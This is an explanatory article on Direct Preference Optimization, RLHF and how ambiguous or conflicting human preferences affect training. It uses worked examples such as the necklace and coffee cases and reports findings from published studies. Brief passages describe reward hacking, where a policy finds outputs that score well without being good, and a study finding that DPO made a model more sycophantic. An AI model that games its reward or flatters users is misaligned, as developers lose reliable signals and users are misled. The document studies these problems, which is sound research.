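# Direct Preference Optimization and uncertainty penalties for ambiguous human preferences

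## Training a language model from pairwise preferences

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fits a language model to human preferences. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labeled with the response somebody preferred. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University introduced DPO in 2023 as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train ChatGPT. Both methods suit tasks where people can easily pick the better of two answers but find it hard to write a rule for a good one.

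The label shows which response won, but not by how much. All ten of ten annotators may have picked the winner, or only six, or a single annotator may have hesitated before choosing it. Standard DPO gives these cases equal weight. Uncertainty penalties change the training objective so that the model relies less on responses or pairs whose reward is uncertain. Estimation uncertainty means that researchers don't yet know what people prefer but could find out by collecting more labels. Inherent ambiguity remains however many labels they collect, because people have no single preference when the call is close, the prompt omits context that would settle it, or tastes differ.

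### From next-token prediction to a policy

A language model begins as a base model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model does not reliably answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages of training, gives the example of a base model that is asked about the capital of Italy and continues with more quiz questions, because one quiz question usually follows another in its training text. Developers correct this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to imitate those responses. SFT makes the demonstrated answers more probable, but it provides no information about which of two passable answers people prefer. Preference training adds that information.

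Mathematically, a language model can be treated as a policy π, which is a probability distribution over all possible responses y to a prompt x. The model produces a response one token at a time, so the probability of the whole response, π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, a response whose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18. For real responses the product is too small to compute with easily, so practitioners use its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. In the example, the log-probability is about −1.71.

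Every additional token adds a negative number to that sum, so a long response nearly always has a much lower log-probability than a short one, regardless of quality. If the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.5, a 70-token response has a log-probability of about −49 and a 470-token response about −326. Preference training therefore uses the change in a response's probability relative to the reference policy, π_ref, which is a fixed copy of the starting model, usually produced by supervised fine-tuning.

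### Collecting the labels

MultiPref is a public dataset of human preference labels for pairs of responses from six language models. It contains 10,461 pairs of responses to 5,323 prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that each pair has four judgements, two from crowdworkers and two from experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field, from a pool of 227 annotators. Annotators either declare a tie or choose the better response and rate it as slightly or significantly better. *Whose Gold?* (2026) describes the resulting five-point scale.

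One MultiPref prompt reads "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" Answer A is 356 words long and gives a numbered list of factors to consider, starting with style. Answer B is 53 words long and begins with the point that the choice ultimately depends on personal preference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this pair in *Diverging Preferences* to illustrate disagreement over length. A buyer who doesn't know where to begin may be glad of the list, while someone who asked in passing may find it absurdly long.

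Researchers usually reduce the four judgements to one before training. According to Zhang and colleagues, the standard practice is to take the majority vote. *ResponseRank* instead drew one of the four at random for its training set, to imitate typical RLHF data collection. It also ignored ties, which made up 26% of the judgements after overlong texts were filtered out. Both methods produce a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The pair does not record dissenting votes or whether the chosen response was slightly or significantly better, and annotators disagree often enough for this missing information to matter.

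The label stands in for the preference probability p, the share of relevant judgements that would favour response A over response B. If three of four annotators preferred A, the natural estimate of p is 0.75. Four judgements are too few for a precise estimate, and a fifth would change it to 0.8 or 0.6.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To train on comparisons, one needs a rule that connects them to a score for each response. Nearly all work in this field uses the rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each response a number, the reward r(x, y), and makes the preference probability depend only on the difference between two rewards:

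P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At z = 0 it equals 0.5. Suppose the long necklace answer has a reward of 1.4 and the short one 0.6. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that about 69% of judgements will favour the long answer.

The inverse of the sigmoid is the logit, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which converts a preference probability back into a reward gap. A probability of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of ln 3, or about 1.10, and a probability of 0.99 to a gap of about 4.6. The logit grows without limit as p approaches 1, so no finite reward gap can represent a unanimous preference (p = 1).

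The formula depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Adding 100 to the rewards of both necklace answers leaves the prediction at 69%. The same holds for any constant added to the rewards of all responses to one prompt, and the constant can differ between prompts. Comparisons within a prompt therefore cannot determine the absolute level of a reward, so it is meaningless to say that a necklace answer and a piece of code both have a reward of 1.4. The derivation of DPO relies on being able to add such constants without changing the predictions.

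Bradley-Terry also cannot distinguish two sources of ambiguity in preference data, indecision and disagreement. A probability of 0.69 might describe a population in which everybody wavers between the two answers, or one in which 69% firmly want the list and 31% firmly want the short reply. The gap is 0.8 in both cases.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF uses these scores in two stages. In the first, developers train a reward model, typically a language model whose output layer they have replaced with one that produces a single number. For each preference pair the training loss is

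−ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

which is small when the model already gives the chosen response the higher reward by a wide margin. With the rewards above, a label in favour of the long answer costs 0.37 and a label in favour of the short one costs 1.17. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average cost over all pairs.

In the second stage, the developers freeze the reward model and train the policy against it, as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The cycle then repeats with responses from the updated policy.

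Reward alone would be a poor target, since the policy could drift into any sort of text that happened to score well. The objective therefore includes a charge for leaving the reference policy:

maximise: expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient beta (β) sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

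To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the two necklace answers are the only possible responses, with rewards of 1.4 and 0.6, and the reference policy produces each with probability 0.5.

| Probability of A and B | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 (reference) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 1.24 | 0.19 | 1.05 | 1.22 |
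| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 1.33 |

At β = 1 the moderate policy has the highest value of the three. At β = 0.1 the extreme policy does, and it gives the long answer almost every time, even though the reward model estimates that 31% of judgements would favour the other answer. This is the expected result of maximising an average reward with a weak penalty, which turns a mild majority preference into near-uniform behaviour.

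DPO has the same objective as reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) shows that the best policy for any given reward has an exact formula, which lets DPO skip the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning.

### Over-optimization

A reward model is estimated from a finite set of comparisons, and the policy is trained against that estimate. Over-optimization occurs when the training objective keeps improving while the real quality of the responses stalls or falls. Early in training, both tend to improve because the policy still produces text similar to what annotators compared. Later, it produces kinds of text for which there are few or no comparisons, and the reward model scores some of these responses too high and others too low. These errors do not cancel, because the training algorithm favours the highest-scoring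 responses and therefore selects those scored too high.

Length is a plausible example. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators, on the whole, preferred longer responses. A reward model trained on such labels might reward length itself. The policy could then lengthen the necklace answer from 356 words to 1,000, and the score would keep rising even after the answer had become too long for most readers.

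*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used fixed rules to compute rewards when training its R1-Zero reasoning model, because its researchers had found that a neural reward model may suffer from "reward hacking" in large-scale training. Reward hacking means finding outputs that score well without being good. The KL penalty is a partial defence, but it penalises a given departure from the reference policy equally whether a thousand comparisons support the reward there or none do. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its objective also relies on a finite set of labels, and the loss on those labels can keep falling after the responses have stopped improving.

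### DPO in published training recipes

Evidence on who uses DPO comes mostly from developers who release their models' weights. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the training methods of proprietary models remain opaque. DPO is common among the open developers, though they disagree about where it belongs in training. *Olmo 3* (2025) used it for preference tuning. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), both Olmo 3 and the earlier Tülu 3 went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is right. Instella-MoE followed the same broad order. The Arabic-centred models in *Jais 2* (2026) went through DPO after instruction tuning.

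Other developers run DPO last or nearly last. In *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral AI describes reasoning models that go through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and finally online DPO. Its instruction-following models skip reinforcement learning. Online DPO takes new pairs of responses from the current policy during training and has a model label them, whereas the original, offline method uses a fixed dataset. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) also places DPO after reinforcement learning. In the DPO stage, its 8-billion-parameter model received only online training. The developers found that online training alone made the 70-billion-parameter model produce short, brittle responses, so they ran an offline stage first.

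The Apertus developers also compared offline and online DPO, starting from the same fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, offline DPO left the score at about 80, while online DPO raised it to 86.1, slightly above the 85.8 from reinforcement learning. This is only one model and one benchmark, but it suggests that the source of the preference pairs can matter as much as the loss function.

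Not all developers use DPO. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that went straight from supervised fine-tuning to training with verifiable rewards. Its developers chose this because a program could check every prompt in their reinforcement-learning data and because noise from a learned reward model might swamp the training signal. NVIDIA's pipeline in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) goes from supervised fine-tuning to verifiable rewards and then to distillation from more than ten specialised teacher models. But no program can check which necklace answer is better, and developers still need some form of preference signal for questions like that.

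In many of these recipes, the preferences no longer come directly from people. Liu and colleagues used pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model the rejected one. For the offline data in *Apertus 1.5*, an AI judge scored responses from 24 models, and the developers paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Such wide gaps between responses should leave fewer close calls in the data, but they do not ensure that the model learns what people want. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often after the DPO stage.

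Some developers no longer treat every label as equally good evidence. Mistral AI's reward model for *Ministral 3* estimates the probability that each response would win, and the loss weights both responses by those probabilities. The online DPO stage in *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) works similarly, so if the reward model gives one response only a 55% chance of winning, the language model is trained toward a correspondingly weak preference.

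## How DPO turns a preference pair into an update

DPO replaces both stages of RLHF with one loss computed directly on the preference pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives this loss from RLHF's objective.

### The best policy for a given reward

Take a single prompt x and suppose, for now, that the developers know the reward r(x, y) of every response. The objective for a policy π is then the average, over responses drawn from π, of

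r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Now build a new distribution, π*, by multiplying each response's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The divisor Z(x), the partition function, is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses. Using this definition to replace π_ref in the objective turns the whole expression into

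β ln Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the KL term depends on the policy, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*, so π* is the best possible policy.

The two necklace answers have rewards of 1.4 and 0.6 and a reference probability of 0.5 each. At β = 1, the formula's two products are 2.03 and 0.91, Z is 2.94, and the best policy gives the long answer with probability 0.69. This policy's objective value is 1.08, slightly above the 1.05 of the 80–20 policy in the earlier table. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives the long answer with probability 0.9997.

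By the same formula, if a share p of judgements favours A over B, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B by (p / (1 − p))^(1/β). A three-to-one majority multiplies the odds by 3 at β = 1, by 9 at β = 0.5, and by 3^10, or 59,049, at β = 0.1.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model because it is a sum over every possible response of every length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens alone.

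### Cancelling the partition function

DPO avoids the sum by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

For the long necklace answer at β = 1, this is ln(0.69 / 0.5) + ln 2.94 = 0.32 + 1.08 = 1.40, which is its original reward. For the short answer, it is −0.48 + 1.08 = 0.60.

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Since Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the response, the term β ln Z(x) is the same for both answers (1.08 in the example) and disappears in the subtraction:

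P(A preferred to B) = σ(β ln(π*(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)) − β ln(π*(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)))

This is the freedom noted earlier to add a constant to all rewards for one prompt without changing any prediction. It also means the cancellation works only for two responses to the same prompt.

The formula now expresses the preference probability through policies alone, with no separate reward. Rafailov and colleagues replaced the unknown π* with the model in training, π_θ, where θ stands for its adjustable parameters, and chose the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. The quantity β ln(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) is the implicit reward of a response. The implicit margin ρ is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and the DPO loss for a pair is

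L = −ln σ(ρ)

The DPO loss has the same form as the reward-model loss in RLHF, with implicit rewards in place of the reward model's scores. Computing it requires the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference policy. The policy does not have to generate any text during training.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that any reward function can be put in the form β ln(π/π_ref) by adding a constant for each prompt, provided the reference policy gives every response a probability above zero. Only one choice of constants works. This result explains the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

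### The two parts of the gradient

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent, which moves θ a small step against the gradient. The slope of −ln σ(ρ) with respect to ρ is −σ(−ρ). The reference policy does not change with θ, so its terms drop out when one differentiates ρ, and the chain rule gives

∇L = −β · σ(−ρ) · [∇ ln π_θ(chosen|x) − ∇ ln π_θ(rejected|x)]

The bracket gives the direction of the update. A gradient descent step pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The weight σ(−ρ) scales the step. It is the probability, under the model's current implicit rewards, that a judge would pick the rejected response, so pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order get the largest updates.

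The table shows this calculation at β = 0.1, the default in the original paper. The log-ratio of a response is ln(π_θ/π_ref), the change in its log-probability since the start of training.

| Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin ρ | Loss | Weight σ(−ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| +5 | −5 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| −5 | −15 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| −10 | +10 | −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 |

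At the start, the policy is a copy of the reference, so both log-ratios are 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Once the chosen log-ratio has risen by 5 and the rejected one has fallen by 5, the weight has nearly halved. A rise of 5 multiplies the probability of the whole response by about 148, but spread over a 470-token answer, it raises a typical token's probability only from 0.500 to 0.505.

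The third row has the same loss as the second even though both responses have become less probable. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while the model becomes less likely to write the response people chose.

The weight helps keep the model's output coherent. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one without this weight. When asked to summarise Reddit posts, the resulting model repeated the word "when" dozens of times. A log-probability has no lower limit, and unlikelihood training keeps pushing down the rejected response's log-probability at full strength. In DPO the weight shrinks as the margin grows, falling to 0.018 at ρ = 4, but it never reaches zero and so sets no upper limit on the margin.

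However, the weight is large whenever the model strongly disagrees with the label, even if the label is wrong. If an annotator clicks the wrong button on a pair that the model ranks correctly, with ρ = −2, the update goes in the wrong direction with a weight of 0.881, more than three times that of a correctly labelled pair at ρ = 1. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as a weakness of the loss and argues that pairs of nearly equal responses can trigger the same strong updates once the model has overfitted. In its analysis, the only protection left in standard DPO is the quality of the reference policy.

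### What the derivation assumes

The algebra is exact, but it relies on assumptions that real preference data may not satisfy. One is that all the labels reflect a single reward function, which Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) call the preference homogeneity assumption in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. It fails when groups of people want different things, because one Bradley-Terry model cannot in general reproduce a mixture of several.

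The sigmoid in the loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, so DPO also assumes that people choose as that model describes. Rafailov and colleagues derived a version for rankings of more than two responses, in which Z(x) also cancels, but the choice probabilities still depend only on reward differences. If tired annotators clicked at random a tenth of the time, no response could win more than 95% of the judgements, however much better it was, whereas the sigmoid approaches 100% as the reward difference grows.

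The third premise, coverage, is that the dataset contains comparisons for the kinds of response the trained model might produce. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) gives a counterexample with three possible responses. The reference policy gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of 0, and the data contain one comparison, in which the first response beat the second. A policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss, even though it produces the third response, which nobody judged, 90% of the time.

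The example is somewhat unfair, because a reference probability of exactly zero violates the condition in Rafailov and colleagues' proof, and a real language model gives every response some probability. But the problem does not depend on the zero. The loss on that comparison depends only on the ratio between the first two probabilities, so it does not constrain where the rest of the probability goes. When Xu and colleagues trained small networks on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model in their RLHF run also overrated responses outside the data, but the KL penalty applied to the responses the policy generated and limited their probability.

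Rafailov and colleagues reduce the risk by drawing both responses in each pair from the reference policy. For public datasets generated by another model, they recommend first fine-tuning the reference policy on the chosen responses, so that it at least resembles that model.

Finally, DPO treats every label as equally good evidence. Its training objective is an unweighted average over pairs, and it treats the reward that best fits the labels as the true reward. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with two responses, one of which has a slightly higher but far less certain estimated reward. A cautious developer would pick the other response, but DPO and RLHF both favour the risky one because they ignore the estimate's uncertainty.

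### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO with models of up to 6 billion parameters, orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models of the time. The main alternative to DPO was proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF.

The DPO paper's most controlled test used film reviews. GPT-2-large, an early OpenAI language model, received the first few words of a review and had to continue it in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the preferences, so the researchers knew the true reward. They generated four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and compared every pair within each set of four, giving 150,000 pairs. Over 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, beating even a version of PPO with direct access to the classifier's scores.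 This is good evidence that DPO optimises its objective efficiently, but the labels all came from one scoring rule, so the test involved no disagreement between people.

The researchers first used human preferences in the experiment on summarising Reddit posts, where they set β to 0.5. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's beat them 57% of the time, each at its best sampling temperature (the setting for how random the output is). When human raters compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On the same comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 47% of the time when prompted to pick the one that better covered the important points, and 54% when also prompted to consider concision.

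The raters agreed with one another on only 65% of these judgements, so DPO's win over PPO was fairly close. They agreed on 87% when they compared PPO's best setting with its worst, where the difference in quality was much clearer.

Both models then summarised news articles, which neither had seen in preference training. DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%. The last task was dialogue, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model and Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations. DPO beat the responses annotators had chosen and did about as well as picking the highest-reward response out of 128. The researchers used this best-of-128 method as a rough substitute for PPO because they could not find a prompt or sampling temperature at which a publicly available PPO model outperformed the 2.8-billion-parameter base model. The dialogue result is therefore weak evidence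 of how DPO compares with a well-tuned PPO.

### Later comparisons with reinforcement learning

Xu and colleagues suspected that researchers had been running PPO badly. On introductory problems from APPS, a programming benchmark, their basic PPO setup cut the success rate of a fine-tuned 34-billion-parameter model from 38.6% to 18.0%. After they normalised the learning signal, enlarged the batches and let the reference model slowly follow the policy, the rate rose to 44.4%. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred the answers from this improved PPO in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and judged the rest ties.

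The gap was widest on CodeContests, a set of competition problems. The fine-tuned model solved 15.2%, PPO raised this to 22.4%, and DPO lowered it to zero and produced many meaningless code fragments. The comparison was uneven, however, because PPO could run test cases on its own new attempts, while DPO learned from a fixed set of correct and incorrect programs.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with both methods on each of five preference datasets and scored the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average. It was 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. The safety figure is misleading because nearly all of it came from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, on which DPO did particularly badly. PPO was marginally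 less safe on three of the other four datasets.

The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. Ivison and colleagues tried DPO on 14 datasets, and the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The fine-tuned model scored 56.8 before DPO, so some preference data made it worse. The algorithms differed by 0.7 points, and DPO needs no reward model and no text generation during training, which helps explain why so many open developers still use it.

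Much of PPO's remaining advantage over DPO seems to come from training on fresh responses. *Humanline* (2025), a paper on the difference between online and offline training, surveys earlier work and reports that online DPO closes much, but not all, of the gap with PPO. It also reports that PPO restricted to a fixed dataset performs about as well as ordinary DPO. Online DPO also outperformed offline DPO in the Apertus experiments, which fits the same pattern.

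*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) gives an example of a problem that fresh responses can correct. Its models turn requests about sound into settings that must follow a strict format. At low β, models trained with offline DPO often broke the format, probably because training widened the margin while the chosen responses became less probable, as in the third row of the table above. Models trained with GRPO, an online reinforcement-learning method, followed the format 100% of the time even at β = 0, because each malformed output immediately received a reward of −1. This is one narrow task, and a program can check the format, which it cannot do for most human preferences.

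Xu and colleagues found that running DPO on newly generated responses made a model safer but left it much less helpful than one trained with PPO. DPO on a fixed dataset produced a model that was safe in 55.4% of cases, or 71.8% when they first fine-tuned the starting model on the dataset's safe responses. Four rounds of DPO on new responses labelled by a reward model raised the figure to 99.9%, about the same as PPO.

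Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe from the data raised safety from 71.8% to 80.8% and improved helpfulness. Also removing pairs in which both responses were safe raised safety to 95.8%, but the helpfulness score fell from 2.46 to −2.86. The safe pairs contained little information about safety but much of the evidence about which safe answer people found more useful.

Training a separate reward model first can help, which is surprising because the reward model learns from the same labels as DPO and can only lose information from them. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) tested several explanations and found most support for one that applies when good answers are easier to recognise than to produce. In that case, a fairly simple reward model can be learnt from the preference data, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies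 that are best for some simple reward.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, analyzed when RLHF or DPO should perform better. With unlimited data and models flexible enough to represent both the true reward and the best policy, the two methods reach the same result. If only the reward model is flexible enough, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and collecting fresh pairs for DPO does not reliably close the gap. If only the policy is flexible enough, DPO does at least as well as RLHF, because RLHF optimizes the policy against an inaccurate reward.

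Limited data can favour RLHF even when both models are flexible enough. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which the reward depends on only k of a response's d features. With n comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least of the order of d/n, while a reward model that exploits this sparsity can reduce the error to roughly k ln(d)/n. With 1,000 features, 5 of which matter, and 10,000 comparisons, these values are 0.1 and 0.0035, ignoring constants. Both methods would eventually find the right reward, but DPO would need far more comparisons.

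## What makes a preference ambiguous

More comparisons give a better estimate of the preference probability p, but they do not show why p is close to 0.5. Annotators may split because the two responses are equally good, because the prompt omits something that would decide which is better, because groups of people have opposing tastes, or because some annotators made a mistake. In all four cases, DPO receives the same kind of data, with some labels favoring each response.

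### Four explanations of a split vote

Suppose two annotators choose the 356-word necklace answer and two choose the 53-word one. This split could have several causes. The answers may be equally good, in which case each annotator could just as easily have chosen the other one, and a model does no harm by giving either. The prompt may lack context, so the annotators filled the gap with different guesses. Two may have pictured a buyer who doesn't know where to begin, and two a person who asked in passing. The annotators may have opposed tastes, so the two who dislike long answers would choose the short one even if they knew all about the buyer. Or all four might actually prefer the long answer, but two of them skimmed it and missed the useful part.

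A 2–2 vote fits all of these stories. Researchers could separate them by asking the same people again or by supplying the missing facts.

| Source of the split | The same annotator judges the pair again | Annotators learn who is asking and why |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good responses | The choice may change | They remain split |
| Missing context | The choice may change with the annotator's guess | They converge on one answer |
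| Opposed tastes | The choice stays the same | They remain split |
| Mistaken labels | The annotator often corrects the mistake | Most mistakes remain |

With enough labels, a majority vote will correct random mistakes as long as annotators are right more often than not. The other three kinds of disagreement are forms of inherent ambiguity.

### Hot and iced coffee

Strong but opposing tastes can look like indifference when the data doesn't record which annotator made each choice. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two simulated annotators, one who loves iced coffee and one who loves hot coffee. In each trial, one of them tastes two coffees at random temperatures and picks the one they prefer.

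Temperature is measured on an arbitrary scale from −10 to 10. The first annotator likes coffee best at −2.5 (iced), and the second, who supplies 60% of the judgements, likes it best at 2.5 (hot). Each annotator almost always picks their favourite when choosing between the two, so iced coffee wins 40% of the time, which is close to an even split.

The simulation's settings also determine the results for lukewarm coffee, which is at 0 on the scale. The table compares the two annotators with a single person who likes both iced and hot coffee.

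| Comparison | Two annotators with opposed tastes | One annotator who likes both extremes |
|---|---|---|
| Iced beats hot | 40% | 73% |
| Lukewarm beats iced | 60% | 2% |
| Lukewarm beats hot | 42% | 4% |

Lukewarm coffee does well with the two annotators because each prefers it to the other's favourite. A single reward function can match shares of 40%, 60% and 42% only by rating all three coffees about equally. When Dumoulin and colleagues trained a model on these judgements as if they came from one person, it learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator enjoys. The same policy would be harmless for people who didn't care about temperature.

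Dumoulin and colleagues repeated the experiment with text. They trained one language model on sentences of up to 20 tokens and another on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. Each model then acted as a simulated annotator and supplied half of the judgements. A third model, trained on the combined preferences, wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator model did. When a single simulated annotator preferred both short and long sentences, the trained model learned to write both. Similarly, a model trained on a divided vote about the necklace answers might write 200-word answers that satisfy none of the voters.

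In the coffee simulation, the researchers separated the two tastes without knowing who made each judgement, but the same technique failed on the sentences.

### How often annotators disagree

Researchers need individual votes to study real disagreement, but public preference datasets had generally provided only one annotator's vote per pair or a combined result. Zhang and colleagues obtained and released the individual annotations for MultiPref and HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 is an NVIDIA dataset of about 12,000 pairs, with prompts mostly from real users. Three to five annotators from a pool of roughly 1,000 crowdworkers in the United States judged each pair.

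The HelpSteer2 annotators scored the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5 instead of comparing responses directly, and Zhang and colleagues converted the scores into preferences. A difference of one point counted as a slight preference and a difference of two or more as a significant one. The version of HelpSteer2 that most people download leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so the researchers put those pairs back.

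*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang et al., 2024) classes a preference as diverging when annotators disagree about which response is better and at least one of them has a significant preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverge, and in HelpSteer2, 24% do. The definition excludes pairs on which every annotator had only a slight preference or declared a tie, which are the most likely to be close calls. The percentages therefore mostly reflect missing context, opposed tastes and mistakes, and they understate the total ambiguity in the data.

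Zhang and colleagues also measured agreement with quadratically weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its distance on the rating scale. On a five-point scale, two annotators who each consider a different response significantly better are four steps apart, so their disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-step disagreement. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so the weighted disagreement was 73% and 61% of what chance would produce.

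### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories.

| Cause | What annotators disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether and how to use lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
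| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a safety concern justifies refusing | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it cannot do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply vs. refuse | Whether to fulfil the request at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse vs. refuse | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
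| Errors | Whether a flaw is present and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 160% because one pair can have several causes. The necklace pair has both an underspecified task, since the prompt does not specify who the gift is for, and a dispute over length. In a clearer case of underspecification, a user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes such a server, and the other displays a command prompt and waits for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request.

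People could disagree about verbosity, format or complexity either because the prompt lacks context or because their tastes conflict. A beginner and a physicist need different explanations of Schrödinger's cat, so stating the reader's background in the prompt would resolve a disagreement about which explanation is better. Which of two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" is funnier is a matter of taste, and readers could still disagree about it with that context.

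Annotators often disagree about refusals because their values differ, for example when a user asks about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. These disagreements are much more common in MultiPref, probably because some of its prompts come from an Anthropic dataset built to test harmlessness.

Demographics explain only some of these differences. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) report that political and racial attitudes correlate with judgements of toxic language. Demographics do not consistently explain people's labels on less socially charged tasks, such as rating sentiment or word similarity. An annotator's age or gender may therefore reveal little about whether they want the long necklace answer.

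### Whether disagreement is mostly noise

Zhang and colleagues found that factors such as verbosity, complexity or different readings of the prompt influenced over 75% of disagreements, while errors appeared in only 14% of cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They therefore reject treating dissenting votes as errors, as majority voting does, and hold that most dissenting annotators had a good reason for their choice.

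The evidence for this is suggestive but incomplete. The researchers inferred the causes from the responses and did not interview the annotators. If one answer is seven times as long as the other, length is an obvious explanation for a split vote, even when the real cause is that someone was tired. A stronger test would check how often unanimous pairs differ just as much in length or format. The errors category covers flaws in the responses, such as invented facts, that some annotators missed or considered unimportant, but not slips caused by tiredness.

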